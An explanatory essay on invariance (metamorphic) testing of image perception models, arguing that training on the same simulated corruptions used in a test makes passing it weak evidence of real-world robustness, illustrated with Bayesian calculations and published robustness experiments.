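# Data augmentation and the circularity of invariance tests for perception models

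## Perception tests without labels, and training on altered images

A perception model is a learned system that turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into labels, bounding boxes or segment maps. Automated cars use such models to find pedestrians and read signs. Developers need to know how a model will behave when images are poor, such as in fog or at dusk, but they seldom have many labelled images from these conditions. Instead, they often alter ordinary images by computer (adding noise, blur or artificial fog) and check that the model's output stays the same, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The same alterations are also standard in training, where they are called data augmentation, so a model trained on artificial fog may pass a test made of artificial fog without being any better in real fog.

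A transformation is an operation t that alters an image x to produce a new image t(x). A transformation family contains all settings of one kind of transformation, such as motion blur at every strength and direction. A corruption is a transformation that degrades the image while people can still recognise what is in it.

### Why there is no answer key

Testers of ordinary software compare a program's output with a specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for perception. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) give the example of a pedestrian in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in the right places is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that rule misses a person in a wheelchair. Nearly all pedestrians are less than eight feet tall, but so are dogs and dustbins. The rules also rely on words such as "leg"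 and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

Engineers therefore specify a concept such as "pedestrian" through the examples in the training set, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because it is finite and may not be representative, while a specification covers an unlimited number of inputs. They also reviewed the software methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Only about half of the verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one, remain usable without a specification. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed people who build driving automation.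 The interviewees struggled to state perception requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and descriptions of the operating conditions instead.

Labelled test images make up for the missing specification, because a person looks at each image and records the right answer. But for a pedestrian detector, that means drawing a box round every pedestrian, and someone must first go out and capture images of any rare conditions. Salay and Czarnecki point out that safety-critical cases are often the rarer ones, so even a representative data set may contain few of them. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) write in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* that weather, camera angle, moving objects and image quality combine in far too many ways for anyone to test by hand.

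### Metamorphic relations and the invariance test

A "test oracle" is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a method for testing programs that have no oracle. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network, where checking the answer directly is impractical. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and compare the distances.

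That equality is a metamorphic relation, a required relation between a program's outputs on related inputs that a tester can check without knowing the correct outputs. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the general form: for all inputs x and y, if x and y stand in a stated relation, then the outputs P(x) and P(y) must stand in another stated relation. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) adds that the relation must be a necessary property of the function the program is supposed to compute. A violation therefore proves that at least one output is wrong. Satisfying the relation doesn't prove the outputs correct, since both may be wrong in ways that still satisfy it.

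Two kinds of metamorphic relation matter for images. If a tester mirrors a street scene, the detector's boxes should appear in mirrored positions; Salay and Czarnecki call this an equivariant. If the tester adds light fog, the boxes should stay where they were. This second kind is the invariance relation:

d(f(t(x)), f(x)) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, d measures the difference between two outputs, and ε is the tolerance. For a classifier, d can be 0 when the two labels agree and 1 when they differ, with ε = 0. Detectors need a looser comparison because their boxes shift slightly from one prediction to the next. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) inserted an extra object into each image and required the detections of all the other objects to stay the same, counting two boxes as the same when they overlapped enough. Even so, the method found 38,345 erroneous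 results from 292,206 input images across eight detectors.

The violation rate is the share of test inputs on which the relation fails. Suppose a team runs a pedestrian detector on eight street images and on copies with fog added. Two boxes match if their shared area is at least half the area they cover together. The difference d is the number of unmatched boxes across both outputs, and the tolerance is 0.

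| Image | Boxes, original | Boxes, fogged | Matched pairs | d | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | holds |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | holds |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | fails |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | fails |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | holds |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fails |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | holds |

The relation fails on three images out of eight, a violation rate of 37.5%. With a tolerance of one unmatched box, only image 5 fails and the rate drops to 12.5%, so a violation rate means little without its tolerance. Because the test uses no labels, image 4 would still count as a pass if a child were standing in the street and the detector missed her both times.

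A test that covers a whole family of transformations must combine the results from different settings. *ML4ML* (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2021) describes a score that counts an image as consistent only if the prediction stays the same at every sampled setting, for instance every rotation from −90° to 90° in steps of 3°. Another option is to average over the settings. The two methods can give very different results. If each of ten settings changes the prediction on 5% of the images, the average violation rate is 5%, while the share of images with at least one violation can be anything from 5% to 50%.

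All of this assumes that the transformation does not change the correct answer. Fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian from everyone, for example, should change the output. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) therefore limits its requirement to the range of changes that do not affect what people see in the image. De Silva and colleagues also warn that a transformation too weak to change anything gives only trivial tests.

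Researchers in automated driving adopted the method early. *DeepTest* (2017) used metamorphic relations to test networks that drive a car. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) lists its transformations, which include changes in brightness and contrast, rotation, blur, fog and rain. *DeepRoad* (2018) states that the predicted steering direction should be about the same on the same road in fine weather and in rain.

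### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means adding transformed copies of training images to the training data, with the label kept or adjusted. It amounts to a change in what training minimises. Ordinary supervised training looks for a model f with a low average loss over n labelled images:

J(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss L is a number that grows as the output f(xᵢ) departs from the label yᵢ. With augmentation the developer also picks a set of transformations and a probability distribution p over them, and training minimises

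K(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ E L(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

where E is the average over transformations t drawn from p. The distribution usually includes the transformation that does nothing, so the model still meets unaltered images. Nobody computes the inner average exactly. The training program draws a fresh t each time an image comes up, and over many passes the draws approximate it. For a transformation that moves objects, such as mirroring, the program has to move the boxes in yᵢ as well.

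In both training and the invariance test, the program computes t(x) and runs the model on it. In training, the program then compares the output with the label and adjusts the model, whereas in the test it compares the output with f(x) and counts the disagreements. The same fog function from a software library can compute t(x) for both.

Developers use the same material for training and testing. Salay and Czarnecki list both training and verification as uses for a partial specification such as an invariance. De Silva and colleagues collected 50 augmentation and image-generation techniques from the literature of 2020 to 2025 and evaluated them as ways to generate test images. Wang and Su did the reverse, retraining a detector on synthetic images that had made it fail. This raised its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 9.3 to 10.5.

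### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Much of the evidence on robustness to altered images comes from one benchmark and its descendants. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to train and compare image classifiers, usually with 1,000 classes. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions, grouped by type, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity and released the 75 resulting sets as ImageNet-C. They also supplied one extra corruption per group for tuning a model before testing it on the main 15.

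| Group | Corruptions in the test | Extra, for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Algorithms produce all of these image alterations. The fog, for example, comes from a procedure that draws a different random cloud-like texture for each image.

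The corruption error here is the share of corrupted images that the model gets wrong, judged against the true labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "Corruption Error", with capitals, for a relative measure. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they add up a model's error over the five severities of each corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The result is a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. The average over the 15 corruptions is the "mean Corruption Error", and ResNet-50, a common baseline network, scores 76.7. Multiplying back by AlexNet's published error rates gives ResNet-50 a plain corruption error of about 54% on fog, 32% on changed brightness, and 61% averaged over all 15 corruptions, compared with an error of 23.9% on clean images.

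Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They want to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model, and they warn that fitting the test corruptions directly would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. Researchers may still train with any other distortion, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring.

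The companion data set, ImageNet-P, measures how often a model's prediction changes. It turns each validation image into short sequences, most with just over 30 frames, that each apply one of ten mild perturbations, such as sliding the image sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of frame pairs on which the predicted class changes. Most sequences compare neighbouring frames, but noise sequences compare each noisy frame with the clean original, which makes the flip probability a violation rate with zero tolerance. When images were gradually rescaled, the class predicted by ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

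### From corruption error to violation rate

Unlike an invariance test, ImageNet-C needs true labels, so results from one do not translate directly into results for the other. For a classifier, though, we can relate the two by counting. Let a be the model's error rate on a set of clean images, b its error rate on the transformed copies, and v the share of images for which its predictions on the clean and transformed versions differ.

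If both predictions are right, both equal the true label and therefore agree. Every disagreement thus involves at least one error, and v can be at most a + b. If exactly one of the two is right, they must disagree. The share of images with exactly one error is at least the gap between the two error rates, so v is at least |a − b|. Together:

|a − b| ≤ v ≤ a + b

If a model has a clean error of 24% and a corruption error of 49%, its predictions for the clean and corrupted versions differ on at least 25% and at most 73% of the images. These error rates are realistic. The first is close to the ResNet-50 figure above. For the second, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured 49.2% on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes several simple transformations, against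 58.1% with default augmentation only. The 73% maximum is unlikely, because the model would have to classify correctly, after corruption, every image it got wrong when clean. If it still gets all of those images wrong, the predictions differ on between 25% and 49% of the images.

The inequality can also be used to bound b, the error rate on the transformed images, when a team has labels for its clean images but no separate labels for the transformed copies. The team measures the clean error rate a and the violation rate v, and b must lie between |a − v| and a + v. With a clean error of 24% and a violation rate of 10%, the error on the transformed images is between 14% and 34%. With no violations it is exactly 24%, because the classifier makes the same mistakes on both sets. The bounds apply only to these transformed images. For detectors, where "correct" means within some distance δ of the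 truth, the upper bound v ≤ a + b still holds if d obeys the triangle inequality and the tolerance is 2δ, because two outputs that are each within δ of the truth are at most 2δ apart.

Within these bounds, one measure can improve while the other gets worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 using stability training, which makes invariance a training goal by penalising differences between the model's output on a clean image and on a noisy version, in this case with uniform noise. Every setting they tried worsened the mean Corruption Error on ImageNet-C, but the best model's average flip rate on ImageNet-P, relative to AlexNet, improved slightly, from 58% to 57%. The two benchmarks use different sets of transformations and the gain is very small, but the result is a reason not to assume that steadier predictions are more accurate.

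Augmentation affects these quantities through the labels. When training on a transformation lowers both a and b, it also lowers a + b, the upper bound on the violation rate. A model that classifies nearly all clean and fogged images correctly must therefore have a low violation rate on that fog.

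## When passing an invariance test is no evidence

A team that tests a pedestrian detector on simulated fog usually wants to know whether the detector has real-world robustness, meaning it performs correctly in the conditions it meets in use, as measured on unaltered recordings of them. Whether a low violation rate is evidence of real-world robustness depends on how a detector without it (a "fragile" detector) would have done on the same test.

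### Definition of a circular test

In what follows, a model passes an invariance test if its violation rate stays at or below a limit that the team fixed beforehand. The test is circular, as a test of some claim about the model, if two conditions hold:

1. The transformations in the test also shaped the model's training.
2. As a result, a model for which the claim is false would be likely to pass too.

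Data augmentation is the usual way to meet condition 1, but stability training meets it too. A team that trains twenty detectors without any fog and keeps the one with the lowest violation rate on simulated fog has also used the test to shape the model. Condition 2 matters because training on a transformation sometimes teaches a model very little. Fragile models then still fail the test, so it separates them from robust ones. A test with fog too thin to change anything is useless but not circular, because fragile models pass it whatever their training.

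Whether an invariance test is circular depends on the model and on the claim. A test that uses a program to add fog to images can be circular for a detector trained on that fog and informative for one trained only on clear images. Even for the detector trained on the fog, the test may be circular as evidence that it works in real fog but sound as evidence that its outputs stay steady when the same program adds fog. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022), a comparison of testing techniques, includes models that were both trained and tested on augmented images. This is a problem only if someone uses the results to draw conclusions about other conditions.

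### The argument

The case against circular tests has three premises:

1. Testers use the invariance relation as a sign of real-world robustness.
2. A pass is a sign of robustness only if fragile models would pass less often than robust ones.
3. Training on the transformation makes fragile models pass nearly as often as robust ones.

It follows that, after such training, a pass says little about real-world robustness.

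Not every tester follows the practice described in the first premise. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (2024) does, claiming that metamorphic testing ensures robust performance in varied real-world scenarios. De Silva and colleagues claim less. They test image search systems and count it as a fault when the top results for an altered query don't belong to the same category as the original query. This rule identifies failures, but it doesn't imply anything about a system that passes.

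Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that any conclusion beyond a model's test score rests on additional assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. They call inferring the model's error on new data of the same kind a "generalization inference", and inferring its performance on related problems or other kinds of data an "extrapolation inference". For extrapolation, they ask for evidence that scores stay similar across those problems and data. Inferring robustness to real fog from a score on simulated fog is an extrapolation.

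The second premise is a general principle of testing, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. According to Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025), data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this principle to algorithms meant to predict one particular thing, and designs its test so that algorithms with the flaw being tested for will probably show it.

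Only the third premise needs experiments, though the upper bound on the violation rate already gives a reason to expect it to hold. If training on simulated fog lowers a classifier's error rate to 2% on clean images and 3% on images with simulated fog, its violation rate is at most 5%, whether its error rate in real fog is 4% or 60%. Mintun and colleagues take it for granted that developers who know the test corruptions can add them to the training images and "trivially adapt" to the test.

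### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change our confidence in a model. Let R be the statement that the model has real-world robustness. Then

P(R | pass) = P(R) P(pass | R) / [P(R) P(pass | R) + P(not R) P(pass | not R)]

Suppose that 30% of the detectors a company develops are robust. If fog was absent from training, 95% of robust detectors and 10% of fragile ones pass the fog test. If the company trained on the test's fog, the figures are 98% and 90%. All of these numbers are invented. For 1,000 detectors they give:

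| | Fog absent from training | Test fog used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust detectors that pass, of 300 | 285 | 294 |
| Fragile detectors that pass, of 700 | 70 | 630 |
| All detectors that pass | 355 | 924 |
| Share of passing detectors that are robust | 80% | 32% |

A pass raises the probability that a detector is robust from 30% to 80% if the training data contains no fog, but only to 32% if it does. Adding fog to the training data also raises the overall pass rate from 36% to 92%. Anyone who saw only the test results would think this was great progress, although the number of robust detectors is the same.

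A pass multiplies the odds of robustness by the ratio of the two pass rates, known as the likelihood ratio or, in this setting, the Bayes factor. The prior odds here are 3 to 7, and the ratio is 9.5 in the first case and about 1.09 in the second. A pass makes robustness at least as likely as not only if the ratio is at least 7/3. If 98% of robust detectors pass, the ratio reaches 7/3 only if no more than 42% of fragile ones do.

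More tests of the same kind add little evidence. Suppose a detector passes ten circular tests, each with a ratio of 1.09. Even if the results were independent among robust detectors and among fragile ones, the ten passes would raise the probability of robustness to only about 50%, well below the probability after one pass in fog that is new to the detector. In practice the increase would be smaller, because the passes share a common cause in the detector's training.

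An outside assessor may not know what the developer trained on. Suppose the assessor thinks the test's fog is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, and that its presence there is unrelated to whether the detector is robust. The average pass rate is then 96.5% for robust detectors and 50% for fragile ones, and a detector that passes has a 45% probability of being robust. Learning that the fog was absent from training would raise this to 80%, so a record of the augmentations used can be more useful to the assessor than another test.

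The weak point of the calculation is the pass rate of fragile models. In general, there is no recipe for the probability of the data if the hypothesis is false, which *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises as a serious difficulty for severe testing. A detector can be fragile in many ways, and the pass rate depends on which of them are common. One could estimate it by training several detectors in the same way, using labelled recordings of real fog to identify the fragile ones, and counting how many of those pass. Without this count, people will disagree about the figure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* points out, Bayes' theorem still holds for each person's own values, so anyone who believes that fragile models pass almost as often as robust ones should give a pass almost no weight.

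Developers can also misread a pass by comparing the robust detector with the wrong alternative. A detector that had never learned to handle fog would have failed, but one that had learned only the simulated fog would have passed, so passing doesn't show that a detector is robust. Mayo discusses the same mistake with swans. A single white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it does very little to show that 90% of swans are white, because so many other percentages remain possible.

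Mayo argues against relying on Bayes factors alone, mainly because they don't depend on how the experimenter decided when to stop collecting data or which hypothesis to report, whereas severity does. Her opponents accept that Bayes factors behave this way and defend them anyway. We don't have to settle that dispute for circular tests, because training on the test makes a fragile model more likely to pass, which lowers both the Bayes factor and the severity.

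### New images and new transformations

An invariance test samples both images and transformations. A team that samples the images carefully may not notice that it has neglected how it samples the transformations.

Suppose the team trained its detector on simulated fog and tests it on 2,000 new street photographs with the same simulated fog added. The detector's output changes on 80 of them, a violation rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1% to 4.9%. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify generalizing from a test: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. New photographs can satisfy all three even though the detector was trained on the same kind of fog. The 4% is then a fair estimate of how often adding fog with this program changes the detector's output on similar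 street photographs. Testing 200,000 photographs would narrow the interval to a width of about 0.2 percentage points, but would still give no estimate for rain, glare or real fog.

Liao and colleagues call a model invariant if it gives the same output for any two images from the same set, where each set contains largely similar images that vary in a single respect, such as rotation or brightness. They consider this almost impossible to measure directly, since nobody can collect all the sets and "largely similar" is imprecise. Testers therefore take a sample of images and apply a family of transformations, which serves as a second sample, to simulate the variation. Adding more images does not show that the simulation resembles the variation that will occur in use.

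Mintun and colleagues suggest thinking of robustness as a second learning problem on top of classification, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny by the standards of machine learning. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic transformations. With so few examples, they argue, it seems necessary to hold out transformations for testing as well as images.

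A rough calculation shows how little a small sample of transformations can establish, even without circularity. Suppose a tester draws 15 transformation families at random from a large population after training is over. If the model passes on all 15, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on no more than about 18% of the population. If the tester draws only one family and the model passes, that limit rises to 95%. Real test families aren't random draws from any known population, so even these limits are optimistic. If the model trained on the chosen families, passing sets no limit at all, because those families are no longer a random sample for that model.

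### Other ways for a test to mislead

Several better-known problems also make test results look too good, but they have different remedies.

| Problem | Do new images remove it? | Do new transformations remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test images leaked into the training data | yes | no |
| Overfitting to the training images | yes, they expose it | no |
| Repeated use of one benchmark | partly | partly |
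| Constant output | no | no |
| Circular test | no | yes, if they differ enough from those in training |

Leakage means that the training data contain some of the test photographs. Overfitting means that a model does much better on its training photographs than on others. In both cases the model has learned something about particular photographs, and testing it on new ones reveals the problem. But a test can be circular even if all its photographs were taken after training ended.

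Repeated use of a benchmark is a less clear-cut case. Researchers keep the methods that score well, so their models gradually become adapted to the benchmark, even if none of them trains on the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the best-known check, in which Recht and colleagues collected new images by ImageNet's original procedure. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models, whereas growing adaptation to the old images would have made it larger. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had collected the data. This result is reassuring about ImageNet's photographs, but it isn't evidence about transformations. If researchers keep choosing augmentation methods by their results on the same 15 corruptions, those corruptions indirectly shape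 the training, and the test can become circular.

A model can pass any invariance test by being consistently wrong, and constant output is the extreme case. A classifier that labels every image "goldfish" has a violation rate of zero under any transformation, as does a detector that never draws a box. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, that classifier would be wrong on 99.9% of the images. Liao and colleagues mention a score called robust accuracy that requires predictions to be both consistent and correct, which excludes this case but needs labels. It's easier to require good accuracy on labelled clean images alongside the invariance test. That excludes the constant classifier but doesn't address circularity, because a model that has learned the simulated fog may well be excellent on clear images.

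A close parallel comes from language models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test data, which everyone regards as cheating, from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training. They consider the second acceptable or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. With the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The difference all but disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar questions. Practice with the type of question would explain that result more easily than memorised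 test questions would.

Their remedy, giving every model the same training before the test, works for comparing models. Applied to perception, it would mean training all the competing detectors on the simulated fog and then comparing their violation rates. That would remove one detector's unfair advantage, but it would also make the test circular for all of them, so the results wouldn't show whether any of them is ready for real fog.

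### When the relation is itself the requirement

One might object that there is nothing suspicious about building a system to pass its tests. Engineers build to a specification and then check that they have met it. For example, a bridge's load test isn't circular just because the designers knew the load.

This is right whenever the relation is the requirement. Suppose a car's camera sends its pictures through a fixed JPEG encoder, and the detections must be the same with and without the compression. The test applies the same transformation that will run in the car, so the team should train on it. If the limit is a violation rate of 2% and the test uses 2,000 new pictures, a detector with a true violation rate of 5% has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, however it was trained. A pass is therefore very strong evidence that the detector meets the limit on pictures of this kind.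 The first premise of the argument is false here, since nobody is using the relation as a sign of something else. How strict the limit should be depends on the application. For example, Liao and colleagues say that detecting vegetables in photographs and detecting people in surveillance footage probably call for different levels of invariance.

Simulated fog is different because the fog program never runs in the car. The team uses the relation as evidence about real weather, so the argument applies in full.

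Even in simple software, a relation can be a real requirement but useless as a test. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, use the sine function to explain metamorphic relations. Few people know the sine of 28° offhand, but it must equal the sine of 388°, because the function repeats every 360°. A programmer might sensibly start by subtracting 360° from any angle of 360° or more until the result is below 360°. This step guarantees the relation for every positive angle, even if the rest of the code returns the angle divided by 360 instead of its sine. The program therefore meets the requirement, but checking the relation can no longer reveal errors in the rest of the code.

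### When augmentation does produce robustness

A more serious objection is that training on simulated fog may help models in real fog. If it does, the models that pass the test after this training are robust, and dismissing their results seems unreasonable.

Augmentation can have benefits beyond the transformation itself. Chen, Poon and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. They removed some of the training images and replaced half of these with transformed copies of the other half, keeping the total the same. They tried rotation, shifting, scaling, mirroring and elastic distortion, one at a time, and then tested the networks on new, ordinary digits. In all five reported comparisons, the network with transformed copies was significantly more accurate. The result is modest, because the comparisons used different training-set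 sizes and different shares of copies, and the researchers claim an improvement only "under certain settings". But the test was not circular, because it measured accuracy on unaltered digits against true labels, and a network that had merely learned to ignore rotation would have gained nothing from that.

Evidence of this kind belongs in the prior. Suppose a company has compared earlier detectors on labelled recordings of real fog and found that 60% of those trained on simulated fog were robust, compared with 30% of the others. A new detector trained on simulated fog then starts with a 60% probability of being robust. If it passes the circular test, with pass rates of 98% and 90% as before, that probability rises to 62%. The company has good reason to trust this detector more than one trained without the augmentation, but it had almost all of that reason before the test. Only tests in real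 conditions, or in others that the training did not cover, can show whether training on simulated corruptions helps in practice.

### What a failure shows

Some testers defend circular tests on the ground that they find bugs. They do, and the same invented numbers show why:

| | Fog absent from training | Test fog used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust detectors that fail, of 300 | 15 | 6 |
| Fragile detectors that fail, of 700 | 630 | 70 |
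| Share of failing detectors that are robust | 2% | 8% |

Once a detector has trained on the fog, failing the test lowers the probability that it is robust from 30% to 8%, while passing raises it only to 32%. Fragile detectors fail five times as often as robust ones but pass almost as often (0.92 times). This fits Mayo's account of falsification, in which a failed test counts against a hypothesis if the hypothesis would very probably have passed had it been true. A robust detector trained on the fog has a 98% chance of passing.

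The failure also points to a defect more directly, because a violation still means a wrong output, whatever the training was. When a detector fails on a transformation it was trained on, there are specific causes to check. The augmentation code may never have run, the program may have moved the objects in the training images without moving their boxes, or the test may use much denser fog than the training did. The test is also useful after a software update, because a detector that used to pass and now fails has probably lost something it had learned.

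A circular test misses most of the fragile detectors it is supposed to find. In the example, it catches 70 of 700, whereas the same test catches 630 when fog is left out of training.

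## Training on the very transformation that is tested

The argument against circular tests depends on the claim that a model trained on a transformation will usually pass a test on it, whether or not the model is robust more generally. The clearest early evidence for this comes from experiments that compared neural networks with people.

### One network for each distortion

Networks trained only on ordinary photographs classify noisy ones poorly. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, had five people and three networks sort photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. When the researchers added a little random noise to every pixel, the accuracy of VGG-16, the best of the three networks, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. People's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. If both VGG-16 figures held for the same set of images,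 the network's predictions would change on at least 45.9% of them when noise was added, so it would clearly fail an invariance test.

Under heavy noise, two of the networks classified almost every image as "bottle". A tester who compared two heavily noised copies of a picture, instead of a noisy copy and the original, would have found hardly any invariance violations.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on the ImageNet photographs in the 16 categories used in the test, about a fifth of the full collection. One network was trained only on ordinary colour images. Eight others were each trained on a single kind of altered image: greyscale, low contrast, blurred, filtered to leave only fine detail, scrambled by "phase noise", rotated, or covered in one of two kinds of pixel noise. Salt-and-pepper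 noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Each distortion was applied at the same strengths in training as in the test.

The specialised networks beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortions they were trained on, though there are no human results for salt-and-pepper noise. The observers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second before a masking pattern appeared, so they might have done better with more time.

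The networks' skill hardly carried over to other distortions. They did slightly better than the network trained on ordinary colour images on a few of these and worse on some. The two kinds of pixel noise look much alike to people, but the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise, and vice versa.

Training on more kinds of image didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained two further networks, one on every kind of image except uniform noise and the other on every kind except salt-and-pepper noise. Each network reached high accuracy on the eight kinds it was trained on but only about 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained only on that noise scored above 70%.

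Suppose one of these networks gets 10% of ordinary images wrong. Its error rate is at least 86% on images with the noise left out of its training, so adding that noise must change its predictions on at least 76% of the images. A team that tested only the distortions used in training would miss this.

The experiment also provides evidence about the pass rate of fragile models, for which the earlier calculation used an invented figure. None of the networks trained on a single kind of image could handle both noises, so all of them were fragile in that sense, but they did well on the kind they were trained on. High accuracy on the distortion used in training therefore did not show whether a network could handle another one.

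The exact figures should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the uniform-noise images were also greyscale and had only 30% of the normal contrast. The network trained without this noise was given greyscale and low-contrast images, but none that combined low contrast with noise, so the combination may account for some of its failure. Second, the experiment tested wider robustness only on other artificial distortions, not on photographs taken in fog or rain.

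### Later and pretrained networks

The 2018 networks were trained from scratch on a fairly small collection of photographs, and two later studies were more encouraging. *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that training a ResNet-50 on carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise also helped with ImageNet-C corruptions it had not been trained on. Training on some distortions can therefore help with others, even in a network of the same design. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that the best networks trained on very large collections matched or beat people on most of the distorted image sets tested. Such collections may already contain similar distortions, so this result doesn't show that training on one distortion protects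 against others.

*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh, 2025) provides a more direct test. It starts with DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, already trained on Cityscapes street scenes. The paper's own method, SegRMT, combines blacked-out or whited-out pixels, damaged lines, lost colour channels and several kinds of noise. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates, searches for the combinations that most damage the network's output while changing the image little. The limit on the change is equivalent to a root-mean-square difference of a tenth of the full brightness range.

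They compared SegRMT with three established attacks, C&W, FGSM and PGD, which use the network's gradients to alter each pixel. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each method's images and tested every copy on the images from all the methods. The scores are mean intersection over union, in per cent, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. PGD appears twice because they ran it with 10 and with 40 steps.

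| Test images | No extra training | Trained on SegRMT | Trained on C&W | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD-10 | Trained on PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.4 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| SegRMT | 6.4 | 53.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| C&W | 21.7 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| FGSM | 11.3 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| PGD-10 | 9.4 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 |
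| PGD-40 | 8.5 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 |

The copy trained on PGD-10 images improved from 9.4% to 68% on those images, and it did just as well on the other gradient-based attacks. On SegRMT images it scored 4%, lower than before the extra training. A team that tested only with gradient-based attacks would have thought this network had become far more robust.

The SegRMT copy, however, improved on attacks that were absent from its extra training, with scores rising to between 45% and 68%. Training on a varied mixture can evidently help against attacks outside that mixture, although SegRMT's own pixel noise may partly resemble the gradient-based changes. The transfer was also mostly one-way, since SegRMT training helped against PGD but PGD training did not help against SegRMT.

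These results appear to come from fixed sets of altered images. A new search aimed at the retrained SegRMT copy might find combinations that damage its output as badly as the first ones did. Mzoughi and colleagues also did not test the copies on street scenes recorded in bad weather, so even the broad improvement may not extend to real conditions.

### Why the learning can stay narrow

Geirhos and colleagues left the cause of the 2018 failures open, listing network design, training data and training methods as possibilities. Later research suggests more specific explanations.

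A network may simply learn the statistics of the noise it is trained on. In an evenly grey patch of nine pixels, salt-and-pepper noise at a strength of 20% leaves four pixels in five unchanged, so taking the median of the nine recovers the true brightness about 99.8% of the time. Uniform noise changes all nine pixels, and the median only cuts the typical error by about half. Averaging would cut it to a third, but on salt-and-pepper noise it smears the black and white specks into the picture. A method that works well on one kind of noise can therefore work poorly on the other.

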